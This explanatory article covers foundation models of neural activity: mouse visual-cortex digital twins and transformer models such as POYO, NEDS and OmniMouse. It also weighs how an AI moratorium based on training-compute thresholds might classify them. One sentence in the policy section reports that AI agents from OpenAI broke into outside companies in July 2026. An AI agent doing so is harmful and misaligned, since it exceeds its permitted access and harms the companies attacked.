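# Foundation models of neural activity: how they work, how they scale, and how a moratorium on AI should classify them

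## What these models are and why a moratorium would have to classify them

A foundation model of neural activity, or neural-activity model for short, is a large artificial neural network trained on recordings of living brains to predict what neurons will do. Given a film that a mouse has never seen, such a model can estimate how thousands of cells in that mouse's visual cortex would respond, without simulating the cells or their wiring.

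*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Natalia Mesa, The Transmitter, 2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the approach behind large language models, training a network on a vast amount of data and then adding more, will also work for brains. In 2026 alone, Meta, Stanford University, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or began building models of human or mouse brains.

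Neuroscientists disagree about whether such predictions will explain anything. People who want governments to halt advanced AI face a different problem with these models. The methods resemble those a halt would ban, but the purpose resembles research that some advocates of a halt badly want to protect.

### What the instruments record

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) held a mouse's head still above a treadmill and played films on a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye. A camera tracked the eye's movement and pupil width, and a sensor on the treadmill measured the mouse's running speed. The researchers had already opened a 4-millimetre-wide window in its skull, over the part of the brain that handles vision. Suppose the film is a single thirty-second clip.

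Their method was *two-photon calcium imaging*. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, and these mice carry a gene for a protein that brightens when calcium is present. A microscope scans the tissue with a laser through the window and measures how brightly each cell glows, about six times a second in most of these recordings. Each scan recorded roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons. The thirty-second clip therefore produces a table with about 9,000 rows, one for each neuron, and about 190 columns, one for each pass of the microscope.

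The main alternative is *electrophysiology*, in which researchers push fine electrodes into the tissue and record the electrical signals of nearby neurons directly. An electrode can take 20,000 or more readings a second, fast enough to catch a single spike, the brief electrical pulse with which one neuron signals to others. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) shows neural responses to the same thirty-second film clip recorded both ways, in different mice. The electrode takes 990 readings in the time the microscope takes to capture one frame.

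Besides speed, imaging and electrodes differ in which neurons they can record. Imaging reaches less than a millimetre into the brain, but it can identify genetically defined cell types and record the same cells over several days. Electrodes reach deep structures, but they sample along a straight line, and software has to work out which neuron produced each spike. Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes, all from the visual cortex of awake mice that saw the same pictures and films. The two methods gave broadly similar results for which stimuli neurons preferred, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data.

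Both recording methods distort neural activity. Calcium imaging exaggerates bursts, so a quick volley of spikes can produce a signal ten times larger than the same number of spikes spread out. Electrode recordings favour the busiest cells and miss or merge the quiet ones. These distortions carry over to models trained on the data. A network trained on calcium imaging, for example, learns to predict the fluorescence and has no access to the underlying spikes.

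Imaging also yields far more cells per animal. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 699 probes in 139 mice across 12 laboratories. The software found 621,733 units, but only 75,708, or about 540 per mouse, passed the checks for being a single, cleanly separated neuron. The imaging collection behind the 2026 model OmniMouse includes recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, or about 31,000 per mouse. The imaging covers only the visual cortex, whereas the probes reached 279 brain areas.

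All such data come in *sessions*, each a continuous recording of one set of neurons in one animal. An imaging session usually lasts about an hour, because the animal's attention drifts and the recording becomes less stable. Experimenters can sometimes find the same cells in the same animal the next day, but no list matches one mouse's cells to another's. Row 17 of one mouse's data table and row 17 of another's describe unrelated cells. Training one network on many animals requires solving this problem first.

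### Encoding, decoding and forecasting

A model might do three things with the table from the thirty-second clip. In *encoding*, it receives the clip, often with the mouse's running speed and pupil width, and predicts the table. In *decoding*, it receives the table and infers what the mouse was watching or how fast it was running. In *forecasting*, it receives the first 29 seconds of activity, sometimes without the film, and predicts the thirtieth.

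Researchers used to build a separate model for each task, and many still do. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained one network for all three tasks, with running speed and eye measurements as the decoding targets. A good encoding model also lets an experimenter try out films that no mouse has watched, as often as needed. A model fit to one animal's recorded neurons for this purpose is called a *digital twin*, and Wang and colleagues made several for the mouse visual cortex.

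### Foundation models and brain emulations

A *foundation model* is a network that its makers first train on large, varied data, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt to new tasks or subjects with little extra data. For example, developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then train it a little further to make a chatbot or a coding assistant. Developers of neural activity models pretrain on recordings from many animals, then adapt the model to a mouse that was not in the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues did this with less than half an hour of recordings from each new mouse as it watched films. A model trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of recordings to reach the same accuracy.

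No two mice share a neuron, so it is not obvious that this should work. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* offers an explanation from recent neuroscience. Much of what a brain area does shows up in patterns across many cells, rather than in cells that each handle one job. When monkeys compare two stimuli in sequence, for instance, all the cells in the prefrontal cortex take part in both the pattern for "what" and the pattern for "when". Researchers can recover such patterns from almost any sample of the cells in an area, and the patterns look alike in different animals that do the same task. A network can therefore find the same structure in two mice's tables even though the rows differ. Neuroscientists cannot yet predict which related tasks will share patterns.

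Popular accounts tend to describe these models as ChatGPT for brains. On a Stanford podcast (*Building AI simulations of the human brain*), Weiler said that the mouse model of Wang and colleagues uses the same kind of algorithm as large language models. That fairly describes the training method, in which a model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted with little further training, but it only loosely describes the network. The model's core combines convolutions, which scan the film for local visual features, with a recurrent network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. Language models use a different design, the transformer, as does OmniMouse.

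A *brain emulation*, by contrast, is a simulation that reproduces a particular brain's function by modelling its cells and connections. Its makers would need to know what the cells are, how they connect and how each kind behaves. The MICrONS project gives an idea of the work involved. It used electron microscopes to map one cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The map contains the detailed structure of about 60,000 excitatory neurons (those that push other neurons towards firing) and 500 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

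A neural-activity model needs none of this, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs without anatomical data. A human version would not copy a particular person either. Dan Yamins, a Stanford computer scientist and psychologist who wants to build one, told Weiler that the aim is to capture general processes such as vision, memory and the control of movement, not any individual's memories. He thought a model of a particular person was well beyond present abilities.

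Yet the two kinds of work help each other. Researchers have to slice up the tissue to map its wiring, so they have only a short time to record the living cells. With a digital twin, they can keep testing the cells' predicted responses afterward. Other MICrONS teams have also used the numbers that the model of Wang and colleagues assigns to each neuron to predict which neurons connect, and their predictions were better than those based on physical closeness alone. Such predictions would be useful to an emulation project.

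### Why a halt would have to sort them

A *moratorium*, in this debate, means a binding halt on developing advanced general AI, with stated exceptions. Supporters fear that developers will build systems more capable than humans before anybody knows how to control them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of this for many years, drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the halt to last until AI development can proceed safely, which they think could take decades.

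Some people who want a halt that long hope that human brain emulation could provide a safe way to end it. They argue, roughly, that no one can yet give a powerful AI system goals that people have good grounds to trust, but an emulation would begin with human motives because it copies a human. If the hardware allowed it to run faster than the original and in many copies, it could do much of the intellectual work that people wanted from advanced AI, including making AI safe. There are many reasons to doubt this plan. For example, a person who thinks at many times normal speed, in thousands of copies, may not stay the person anyone agreed to trust. But anyone who accepts the plan needs emulation research to stay legal for as long as the halt lasts.

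Neural-activity models fall on both sides of that line. They are useful to brain research, including research that might one day support emulation, but they are also large networks pretrained on as much data as their makers can collect, using the same kind of hardware as a language model.

The rules under discussion mostly concern the second fact. They usually count the FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, in a training run, which is the standard measure of the computing it used. MIRI would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid those above 10^24. The count measures the size of a run but not the purpose of the network. MIRI would also restrict some kinds of AI research, and hopes to make the restrictions narrow enough that other fields hardly notice. Neural-activity models are a test of whether that is possible, because they belong to both AI and neuroscience.

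The fear behind the compute limits comes from the history of language models. These models follow a *scaling law*, a regular relation between a model's error and its size, its data or its training compute. Typically, each tenfold increase in one of these cuts the error by about the same proportion. As the error fell, language models gained abilities that no one had trained individually, such as translation, programming and arithmetic. A system whose abilities spread to new domains as it is scaled up is a *general learner*. If neural-activity models are also general learners, the exception for neuroscience could become a loophole in the ban, but if they only get better at predicting neurons, banning them would sacrifice useful science for very little safety. Willeke and colleagues, who study the scaling of mouse models, raise the possibility that larger and richer datasets might unlock new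 capabilities, as happened with language.

### Where the calls for a pause stand

No one has had to classify these models yet, because no moratorium appears to exist. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pressure rose sharply after AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside companies in July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), and the White House reached an accord with the main developers.

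That accord rests on voluntary commitments, and binding rules have only been proposed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that US lawmakers presented a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a federal department to police the industry. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until federal rules are in place. The Senate and House versions were both still in committee in November, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). In October, more than two dozen academics proposed a pause of about ten years, which governments would enforce by requiring chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* and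 noted that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI by regulation.

AI companies have proposed limits on development, and Anthropic has voluntarily delayed some of its own work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published proposals for legislation that include safety tests that would let the government block a model, and possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller research runs continue (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Within hours OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass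 humans. Companies can reverse voluntary delays, and press coverage up to early December 2026 describes no binding halt.

Anyone drafting a moratorium on advanced AI will have to define what it covers, and laboratories that train networks on recordings of mouse brain activity will want to know whether they may continue. Should the moratorium permit neural-activity models as tools of neuroscience or restrict them as general learners, and what rule could distinguish the two?

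## How a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex works

A digital twin predicts the activity of every neuron under the microscope from the film a mouse is watching and a few measurements of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues built theirs from four modules. The *perspective* module corrects for where the mouse is looking, the *modulation* module tracks its running and pupil size, the *core* extracts visual features from the film, and the *readout* turns those features into each neuron's predicted activity. Training adjusts all four modules together to reduce errors in the predictions.

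### From the screen to the neuron

The same spot on the monitor lands on different parts of the retina as a mouse's eyes move, and it also varies between mice because no two sit in exactly the same position. The perspective module treats the retina as a grid on a sphere and the monitor as a flat plane that it can shift and tilt. A tiny network converts the pupil's position in the eye camera's image into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces a ray from each point on the retinal grid to the monitor and takes the brightness of the film where the ray lands, which gives an estimate of the film from the mouse's viewpoint.

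Neurons in the visual cortex also respond differently when a mouse runs or when its pupils widen, a sign of arousal. The modulation module is a small *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), a recurrent network that updates a summary of the past at each step and learns what to keep in it. It combines the mouse's running speed and pupil size with its previous summary and outputs a short list of numbers representing the animal's current state. The model copies this list to every position in the visual field before passing it to the core.

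The core holds most of the model's capacity. Its first stage is convolutional, with three blocks of filters that slide over the film across height, width and time and respond to local patterns, such as an edge moving to the right. The filters cover only current and earlier frames, so the model cannot use the future to predict the present. The next stage is recurrent. Its cells are also LSTMs, but each keeps a whole map of the visual field instead of a short list of numbers. At each moment, the cells combine the filters' output, the mouse's state and their own maps from the previous moment. This stage seems to matter a good deal. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading foundation model of neural activity with the same sequence of filters, recurrence and readout, and found a jump in its capabilities at the recurrent stage.

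Wang and colleagues built two versions of the core. One has only the convolutional and recurrent stages. The other adds *attention*, the central operation of a transformer, to the recurrent cells. Attention computes how much each position in the visual field should contribute to the value at every other position at the same moment. The recurrent cells still carry information from one moment to the next, so this version is not a transformer. A transformer language model has no recurrent cells and uses attention to connect the words of a text directly.

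The two versions were about equally accurate with the full amount of data, but the version without attention was better with only four minutes of film per mouse. Wang and colleagues thought that convolutions might suit vision better when data are scarce, but they also had not tuned the attention version as thoroughly as they could have. They released the attention version as software. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later added that the model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of four copies of the modulation module, core and readout, each with its own parameters. The correction did not change the results.

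The readout gives each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights, one for each feature in the core's output. Suppose neuron 17 responds to edges that drift rightward in the upper left of the mouse's view. Training should place it in the upper left and give large weights to the features that track rightward motion. To predict the neuron's activity, the readout multiplies each of the 512 feature values at that position by its weight and adds up the results plus a constant. It then takes the exponential, which keeps the prediction above zero. Using a single position for each neuron is consistent with biology, because a neuron in the visual cortex responds mainly to a small patch of the view, its *receptive field*.

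This division solves the problem that the same row in two mice's data tables describes unrelated cells, because each cell gets its own readout while all mice share the core. Before this model, Lurz and colleagues (2021) and Franke and colleagues (2022) had paired a shared convolutional core with a separate readout for each animal, according to *V1T* (2023), which uses a vision transformer as the core.

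### Training the core and moving it to a new mouse

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The training target was each neuron's firing, which software estimated from its fluorescence. To match the film's frame rate, the researchers interpolated these estimates from about six values a second to thirty. Interpolation adds no information, so the twin cannot reveal timing much finer than the microscope captured.

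During training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. For a predicted response r and a recorded response y, the loss is

r − y log r

summed over all neurons and moments. It is lowest when r equals y. It also treats the same error more leniently when a neuron is very active. Overshooting by 2 adds 0.61 to the loss if the recorded response is 2, but only 0.09 if it is 20. That suits neurons, whose responses usually vary more from trial to trial when they fire more. In tests on individual recording sessions, this loss beat the more common squared error by 9.6%.

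To adapt the model to a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted only the other three modules. They did this for four new mice, using seven amounts of film between 4 and 76 minutes. For comparison, they trained a complete model from scratch for each mouse and amount of film. Any advantage of the twins over these individual models had to come from the frozen core.

They scored the models on films that they had kept out of training and shown to the mice several times. A neuron responds a little differently each time it is exposed to the same film, and no model can predict that variation. The score therefore divides the correlation between the predicted and the average recorded response by the neuron's *noise ceiling*, the best correlation that any model could reach. For N repeats, the ceiling is

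√[(N × V − v) / ((N − 1) × V)]

where V is the variance over time of the average response and v is the average variance of the single responses. If a neuron responds identically every time, V equals v and the ceiling is 1. If its responses are pure noise, averaging shrinks the variance to V = v/N, and the ceiling falls to zero.

The twins passed a median score of 0.65 with less than half an hour of film, while the individual models did so only after more than an hour. That score is good by the standards of the field, but its square is 0.42, so a model that reaches it accounts for only about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

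The advantage matters most when researchers cannot collect more data. In the MICrONS mouse, for example, they had to fit 14 scans into a short period and got an average of only 42 minutes of training data per scan. Individual models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on these scans, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for twins with the frozen core.

Both the design and the amount of data contribute to this accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained an individual model on three older recordings, it was 25 to 46% more accurate than the best previous model trained on the same data, so more data cannot explain the gain. Individual parts of the design had small effects. Removing the correction for eye position reduced accuracy by 2.3%, removing the input for running and pupil size reduced it by 2.8%, and using filters that cover time as well as space improved it by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues concluded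 that their larger dataset was the main reason for the model's performance, and compared this to the scaling laws of language models. Their evidence is that accuracy rose with the minutes of film from one mouse, a much smaller test than adding thousands of animals.

### Stimuli outside the training films

Models that predict responses to natural films have often failed on the simple artificial patterns that vision researchers use. To test for this, Wang and colleagues showed the four new mice five kinds of stimulus that no part of the model had trained on:

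- still photographs
- small striped patches that drift across the screen
- dots that flash at different places
- noise patterns that move in one direction
- fields of random dots in which half or all of the dots move together

The twins beat the individual models on every one of these stimuli. For the striped patches, the twins passed a median score of 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural film from the new mouse, while the individual models needed more than an hour.

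A stricter test is whether the twin reproduces the properties of individual neurons. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at one angle, their preferred angle, which researchers have measured for decades. Wang and colleagues played moving noise at 16 angles to three new mice and to their twins, and compared the preferred angles of about 30,000 neurons. In the 11% of neurons that were most selective in the twin, the median difference between twin and mouse was 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, it was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees. Receptive fields measured with the flashing dots differed by a median of about 2 degrees of the mouse's view, but this comparison covers only strongly selective neurons, because most neurons did not respond selectively enough to the dots for a good comparison.

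The claim that the model generalises rests on this result, which is impressive for a model of the brain. But the new stimuli were all visual, and the model only predicted activity in the mouse visual cortex. This generalisation is much narrower than the range of abilities that supporters of a moratorium fear.

### Checking the twin against the tissue

The MICrONS dataset allows a different test because it combines the activity of more than 70,000 neurons with an electron-microscope map of the same tissue (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Wang and colleagues fitted a twin to these recordings and treated each neuron's 512 readout weights as a *functional bar code*, a summary of the visual features that drive the neuron. They then used simple classifiers to try to predict each neuron's anatomy from its bar code.

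The bar codes predicted which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance, and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance. Different cell types sit at different depths, and the microscope gets a noisier signal from deeper cells, so a bar code might predict type only because it encodes depth. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a classifier that used depth alone with one that used depth and the bar code. Adding the bar code improved the predictions, but 32% accuracy is too low to identify a cell's type reliably.

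Bar codes also contain a little information about the shape of *dendrites*, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology in the mouse visual cortex* (Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dendrites of some neurons in layer 4 of the cortex avoid layer 5 below. A layer 4 neuron's bar code predicted how strongly its dendrites avoided layer 5, with a correlation of 0.41. Depth was again a confound, since it alone explained 21% of the variation between neurons, and depth with the bar code explained 28%.

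In the most important test, which concerns wiring, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, examined whether neurons that respond to the same things are more likely to connect. They started with 148 neurons whose *axons* (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) proofreaders had traced by hand, and identified 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. Neurons with similar responses might connect just because they lie near one another, so the researchers also looked at neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and at neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

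Ding and colleagues measured how similar two neurons were by comparing the twin's predictions of their responses to 250 new ten-second clips. The real mouse had seen only six clips more than once. The researchers tested this method in separate mice, using the similarity of neurons' recorded responses to 30 clips as the benchmark. The twin's estimates came closer to the benchmark than estimates from recordings of six clips did.

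Pairs that shared a synapse were the most similar, pairs that came close without connecting were less similar, and pairs that never came close were the least similar. The pattern held within visual areas and between them. Ding and colleagues call this rule *like-to-like* connectivity, and earlier studies had found it in smaller pieces of tissue. Ding and colleagues also found the pattern using only the mouse's recorded responses, so the finding does not depend on the twin being accurate.

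The twin did let Ding and colleagues separate the location in the visual field that a neuron responds to from the features it responds to, which would have been difficult with the recordings alone. They could do this because the readout stores a neuron's position separately from its feature weights. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in both respects. Once an axon and a dendrite were close, similar features made a synapse more likely but similar positions did not. In the primary visual cortex, similar positions were associated with fewer synapses.

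This falls well short of predicting a wiring diagram, so an emulation project would still need a map of the actual connections. The rule changes the odds of a connection, sometimes only slightly. The correlation between the similarity of two connected neurons and the size of their synapse was also weak, at 0.032. The data come from one mouse, and Ding and colleagues left out neurons that the twin predicted poorly. They also point out that their map misses some real synapses, so some connected pairs were counted as unconnected, which would make the rule look weaker than it is.

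### Running an experiment on the twin

A researcher looking for the image that most excites a particular neuron can show a living mouse perhaps a few thousand images in one session. She can test far more on a digital twin. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports a search of more than a million images for each neuron. Showing a mouse a million images at half a second each would take nearly six days of uninterrupted recording.

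She can also create the image from scratch. The twin is a chain of mathematical operations, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's predicted response. It changes the pixels in the direction that raises the predicted response, recalculates, and repeats until the response stops growing. The researcher then finds the same neuron in the same mouse, often on a later day, and shows the mouse the image. If the neuron responds more strongly to it than to other images, the prediction was right. Neuroscientists call this cycle of recording, modelling and returning to the animal an *inception loop*.

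More elaborate experiments work the same way. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, one that prefers a fixed pattern and one that accepts many variations. To study the fixed part, the researchers kept the variable part of each neuron's best image, filled the rest with each of 10,000 pieces of photographs, and looked at how the coarseness of the detail in these pieces affected the predicted response. A live mouse could not stay attentive through that many trials for every neuron.

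These predictions have a good record when researchers have checked them. Ding and colleagues write that they and others have confirmed, in living mice, model predictions of which natural and synthetic images excite a neuron most. But most predictions go unchecked. The dual-feature study lists as its first limitation that its conclusions, which also concern the images that suppress a neuron, rely heavily on predicted responses. Ding and colleagues advise independent experiments in animals whenever someone tries a twin on a new type of stimulus. The receptive fields in their own twin sat closer to the centre of the monitor than those from classical measurements, and they could not tell whether this was an error in the model or an improvement on the classical method.

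These experiments need little computing power. The twin of the MICrONS mouse is available to download, and the software runs on a consumer graphics card or, more slowly, without one. A limit on large training runs would therefore not stop anyone from using a finished twin.

### What the twin leaves out

The model covers only parts of the visual cortex. Within them, it covers only excitatory neurons, because no others carried the fluorescent protein. Other groups have built similar but separate models for other brain regions. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a twin of the signals that the eye sends to the superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to direct the gaze. Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a model on 42 hours of natural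 sounds and the responses of more than 3,000 neurons in ferrets.

The mice also had no task and no reward. Their heads were fixed, and although they could run on the treadmill or look around, nothing they did changed the film. Much of what a brain does is choose actions and deal with the results, and recordings of passive viewing contain little of that. *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats* (Lowet, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) went further by training a transformer on the flights that bats chose to make and on activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The transformer predicted both the activity and the behaviour.

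Neurons in the twin do not affect each other, either. The core computes features from the film and the mouse's state, and each neuron's readout turns them into a prediction without using any other neuron's activity. Deleting neuron 17 from the twin would not change the prediction for neuron 18, even if the two share a synapse in the mouse. A twin therefore cannot predict the effect of silencing a cell or cutting a connection, which a brain emulation should be able to do.

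The twin also does not learn from the films it processes. Its recurrent cells carry information from earlier in a film, but its weights stay the same. Experience changes a real visual cortex, so if the mouse later learned that a certain pattern meant food, its neurons might start to respond differently. Researchers would then have to record them again and refit the twin.

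## How transformers are trained on neural activity

A digital twin uses recorded activity only as the target of its predictions. A network that also takes recorded activity as input can forecast the next second of activity from the previous one, estimate some neurons' activity from that of others, or infer what the animal is doing. Most networks of this kind are transformers, and their designers must decide what counts as a token.

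A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called *tokens*, and in each layer attention lets every token use information from the others. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, and the network stores a table with one vector for each entry in a fixed vocabulary. The word "mouse" has the same row of the table wherever it appears, so every training text that contains it helps train that row.

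Brain recordings have no such vocabulary, because each session records different neurons. A table built from 300 sessions has no rows for the neurons in session 301. Transformer designers solve this much as the twin's makers did, by learning some parameters separately for each session and sharing the rest of the network. Their designs differ in where the session-specific parameters go and in how much activity one token covers.

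### One token per moment

The Neural Data Transformer (NDT), which Joel Ye and Chethan Pandarinath introduced in 2021, combines the activity of all the recorded neurons in a short time window into one token. Suppose a recording covers 330 neurons. In a 20-millisecond window, most of them stay silent and a few fire once or twice, which gives a list of 330 spike counts. The network multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector of fixed length, which is the token. Two seconds of recording become 100 tokens.

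The matrix has a set of weights for each neuron, so it fits only one session. To train on many animals, researchers can learn a new matrix for each session. Each matrix maps that session's neurons to vectors of the same length, and a single transformer processes the vectors from all the sessions. This keeps the sequences short, but the transformer cannot weigh one neuron against another within the same window, because the matrix has already mixed them.

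### One token per spike

POYO, which Mehdi Azabou and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every spike its own token. The token combines the time of the spike with an *identity vector*, a list of learned numbers for the neuron that fired. Identity vectors start random, and training adjusts them to help the network interpret each neuron's spikes. If a neuron tends to fire just before a monkey reaches to the left, its vector should come to resemble those of other neurons that do the same, including neurons in other monkeys.

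POYO uses exact spike times, so it does not need to sort spikes into windows. But the number of tokens is large and unpredictable. If 330 neurons fire five times a second on average, one second produces 1,650 tokens, and a burst of activity produces many more. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the computation.

POYO solves this with *cross-attention*, in which one set of vectors gathers information from another. The network has a fixed number of learned vectors, called *latents*. Each latent takes a weighted mixture of the spike tokens, and the later layers work only on the latents, so those layers need the same amount of computation however many spikes arrive. To predict behaviour, the network uses cross-attention again to gather the relevant information from the latents into a *query*, a vector that specifies what to predict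 and at what time.

Calcium imaging doesn't record separate spikes, so POYO+, the 2025 successor to POYO, also includes the size of a neuron's response in the token. Willeke and colleagues describe it as the largest single-cell model for decoding behaviour, with about 100,000 neurons. It can also perform classification tasks, such as identifying the angle of a striped pattern from the neurons' responses. Neither POYO nor POYO+ predicts neural activity.

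### Training in both directions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, wanted one network that could predict behaviour from activity and activity from behaviour. Their model, NEDS, goes back to one token per 20-millisecond window, with a separate input matrix for each session. Behaviour gets tokens of its own, and the tokens for activity and behaviour enter a shared transformer as a single sequence. The training method is *masking*, in which the researchers hide part of the data and the network learns to fill it in. For each sequence, NEDS picks one of four masks at random:

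- hide all the neural activity and predict it from behaviour
- hide all the behaviour and predict it from neural activity
- hide random tokens and fill them in from the same kind of data
- hide random tokens and fill them in from both kinds

After training, the choice of mask determines the task. NEDS works as an encoding model when the activity is hidden, although its inputs are behaviour and task features instead of a film, and as a decoding model when the behaviour is hidden. Zhang and colleagues sometimes provided only one behavioural variable during training, so that they could later rank the variables by how well each explains the activity.

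One study used electrode recordings from 83 mice, which ten laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory consortium collected under the same protocol. In each trial, the mouse decided whether a stimulus was on the left or the right. In some blocks of trials, one side was four times as likely as the other, so a mouse could do better by learning the odds. The study's model learned to predict the mouse's choice, the type of block, how fast the mouse turned a wheel and how its whiskers moved.

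Zhang and colleagues pretrained NEDS on 73 of the mice and adapted it to the other ten, using 70% of each new mouse's trials for training and 20% for the final test. NEDS decoded better than POYO+ and NDT2, a version of NDT for many animals that they had to reimplement. Its internal representations also predicted which brain regions the neurons came from, although it wasn't trained to do this. Zhang and colleagues call this an emergent property, but it is modest compared with a language model learning to program. All 83 mice performed the same task, so the result shows that the model transfers between animals, but not whether it would transfer to a different task.

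### OmniMouse's tokens

Unlike these models, OmniMouse receives the film the animal is watching. It combines ideas from all of them. It uses identity vectors and cross-attention as POYO+ does, and switches between tasks by masking as NEDS does. Each *chunk* of its training data contains two seconds of neural activity, film and behaviour from one session.

The microscopes took between 6 and 14 readings of each neuron per second, and Willeke and colleagues interpolated these to 30 per second. A two-second chunk therefore has 60 values per neuron. A learned filter covers ten values at a time and moves forward by five, which gives 11 overlapping tokens for each neuron. Each token spans a third of a second and is based on only two to five real readings.

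The film has 60 greyscale frames of 36 by 64 pixels. The first ten layers of Hiera, a vision transformer, turn them into 3,840 video tokens, one for each position on an 8 by 16 grid at each of 30 moments. Willeke and colleagues started these layers from random weights, so the model has no earlier training on other videos. The behavioural data consist of five traces: running speed, the pupil's horizontal position, its vertical position, its size, and how fast its size is changing. Each trace becomes one token that covers the whole two-second film.

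A neural token also has to indicate which neuron it came from. OmniMouse adds an identity vector to it:

ID = W_u E_u(n) + W_s E_s(i) + W_a E_a(i)

Here E_u, E_s and E_a are tables with one row for each neuron, session and animal in the dataset, respectively. E_u(n) is the row for neuron n, E_s(i) is the row for session i, and E_a(i) is the row for the animal in that session. Each row holds 256 numbers. The matrices W_u, W_s and W_a project the rows to the width of the transformer, which is 768 numbers in the OmniMouse-80M version. Two neurons recorded from the same mouse on different days therefore have the same animal term but different neuron and session terms.

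The rows need to be short because there are so many of them. OmniMouse-80M has about 115 million parameters in the network shared by all sessions and another 779 million in the identity tables. Nearly nine-tenths of its parameters are therefore specific to particular neurons in particular mice. Willeke and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the tables grow with every neuron added.

Every batch comes from a single session, so Willeke and colleagues assign groups of sessions to particular graphics processors, each of which stores the identities for its own sessions. The processors only need to synchronise the shared network. The largest version used up to 80 processors.

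### The 119 masks

OmniMouse uses a mask to determine which parts of the chunk the network receives and which parts it has to predict. The neural target is always the final second of activity from 3,072 randomly chosen neurons. The rest of the mask has 119 possible combinations, and each training step uses one at random.

Some masks provide the neurons' earlier activity, so the task is forecasting. Some provide the activity of other neurons during the same second, which Willeke and colleagues call *population prediction*. Some provide both. The number of visible neurons is 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096. Of the 119 masks, 37 hide the whole film, and the rest provide some or all of its frames. Thirteen masks hide the behaviour and make it a target as well.

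This variety discourages the network from relying on one source of information and lets researchers compare sources after training. Willeke and colleagues found that one second of past activity predicts the next second about as well as the whole two seconds of film does. When they also provided the film, extra neurons kept improving the population predictions. The activity of neighbouring neurons therefore contains information that the film does not, such as how alert the mouse is.

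This link between neurons, which the digital twin lacks, is statistical. If neurons 17 and 18 both fire more when the mouse is alert, OmniMouse can use one's activity to predict the other's even if no synapse connects them.

### One training example

Suppose a training step uses two seconds from a session with 9,000 neurons. It samples 4,096 of the neurons and makes 3,072 of them targets. It then picks a forecasting mask, which gives the model the first 25 of each sampled neuron's 60 values and all five behaviour traces, but not the film. The model has to predict the last 30 values for the target neurons. The five values in between stay hidden because interpolation blends neighbouring readings, so a value next to the target could reveal part of it.

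*Encoding.* Four overlapping ten-value windows fit into the 25 visible values, so the neurons supply 16,384 tokens, and behaviour adds five more. The encoder gathers this information into 4,096 latents. Of these, 3,840 are 640 learned vectors repeated at six points in time, and each attends only to tokens near its own time. The other 256 attend to the whole chunk, so that information can pass between distant moments.

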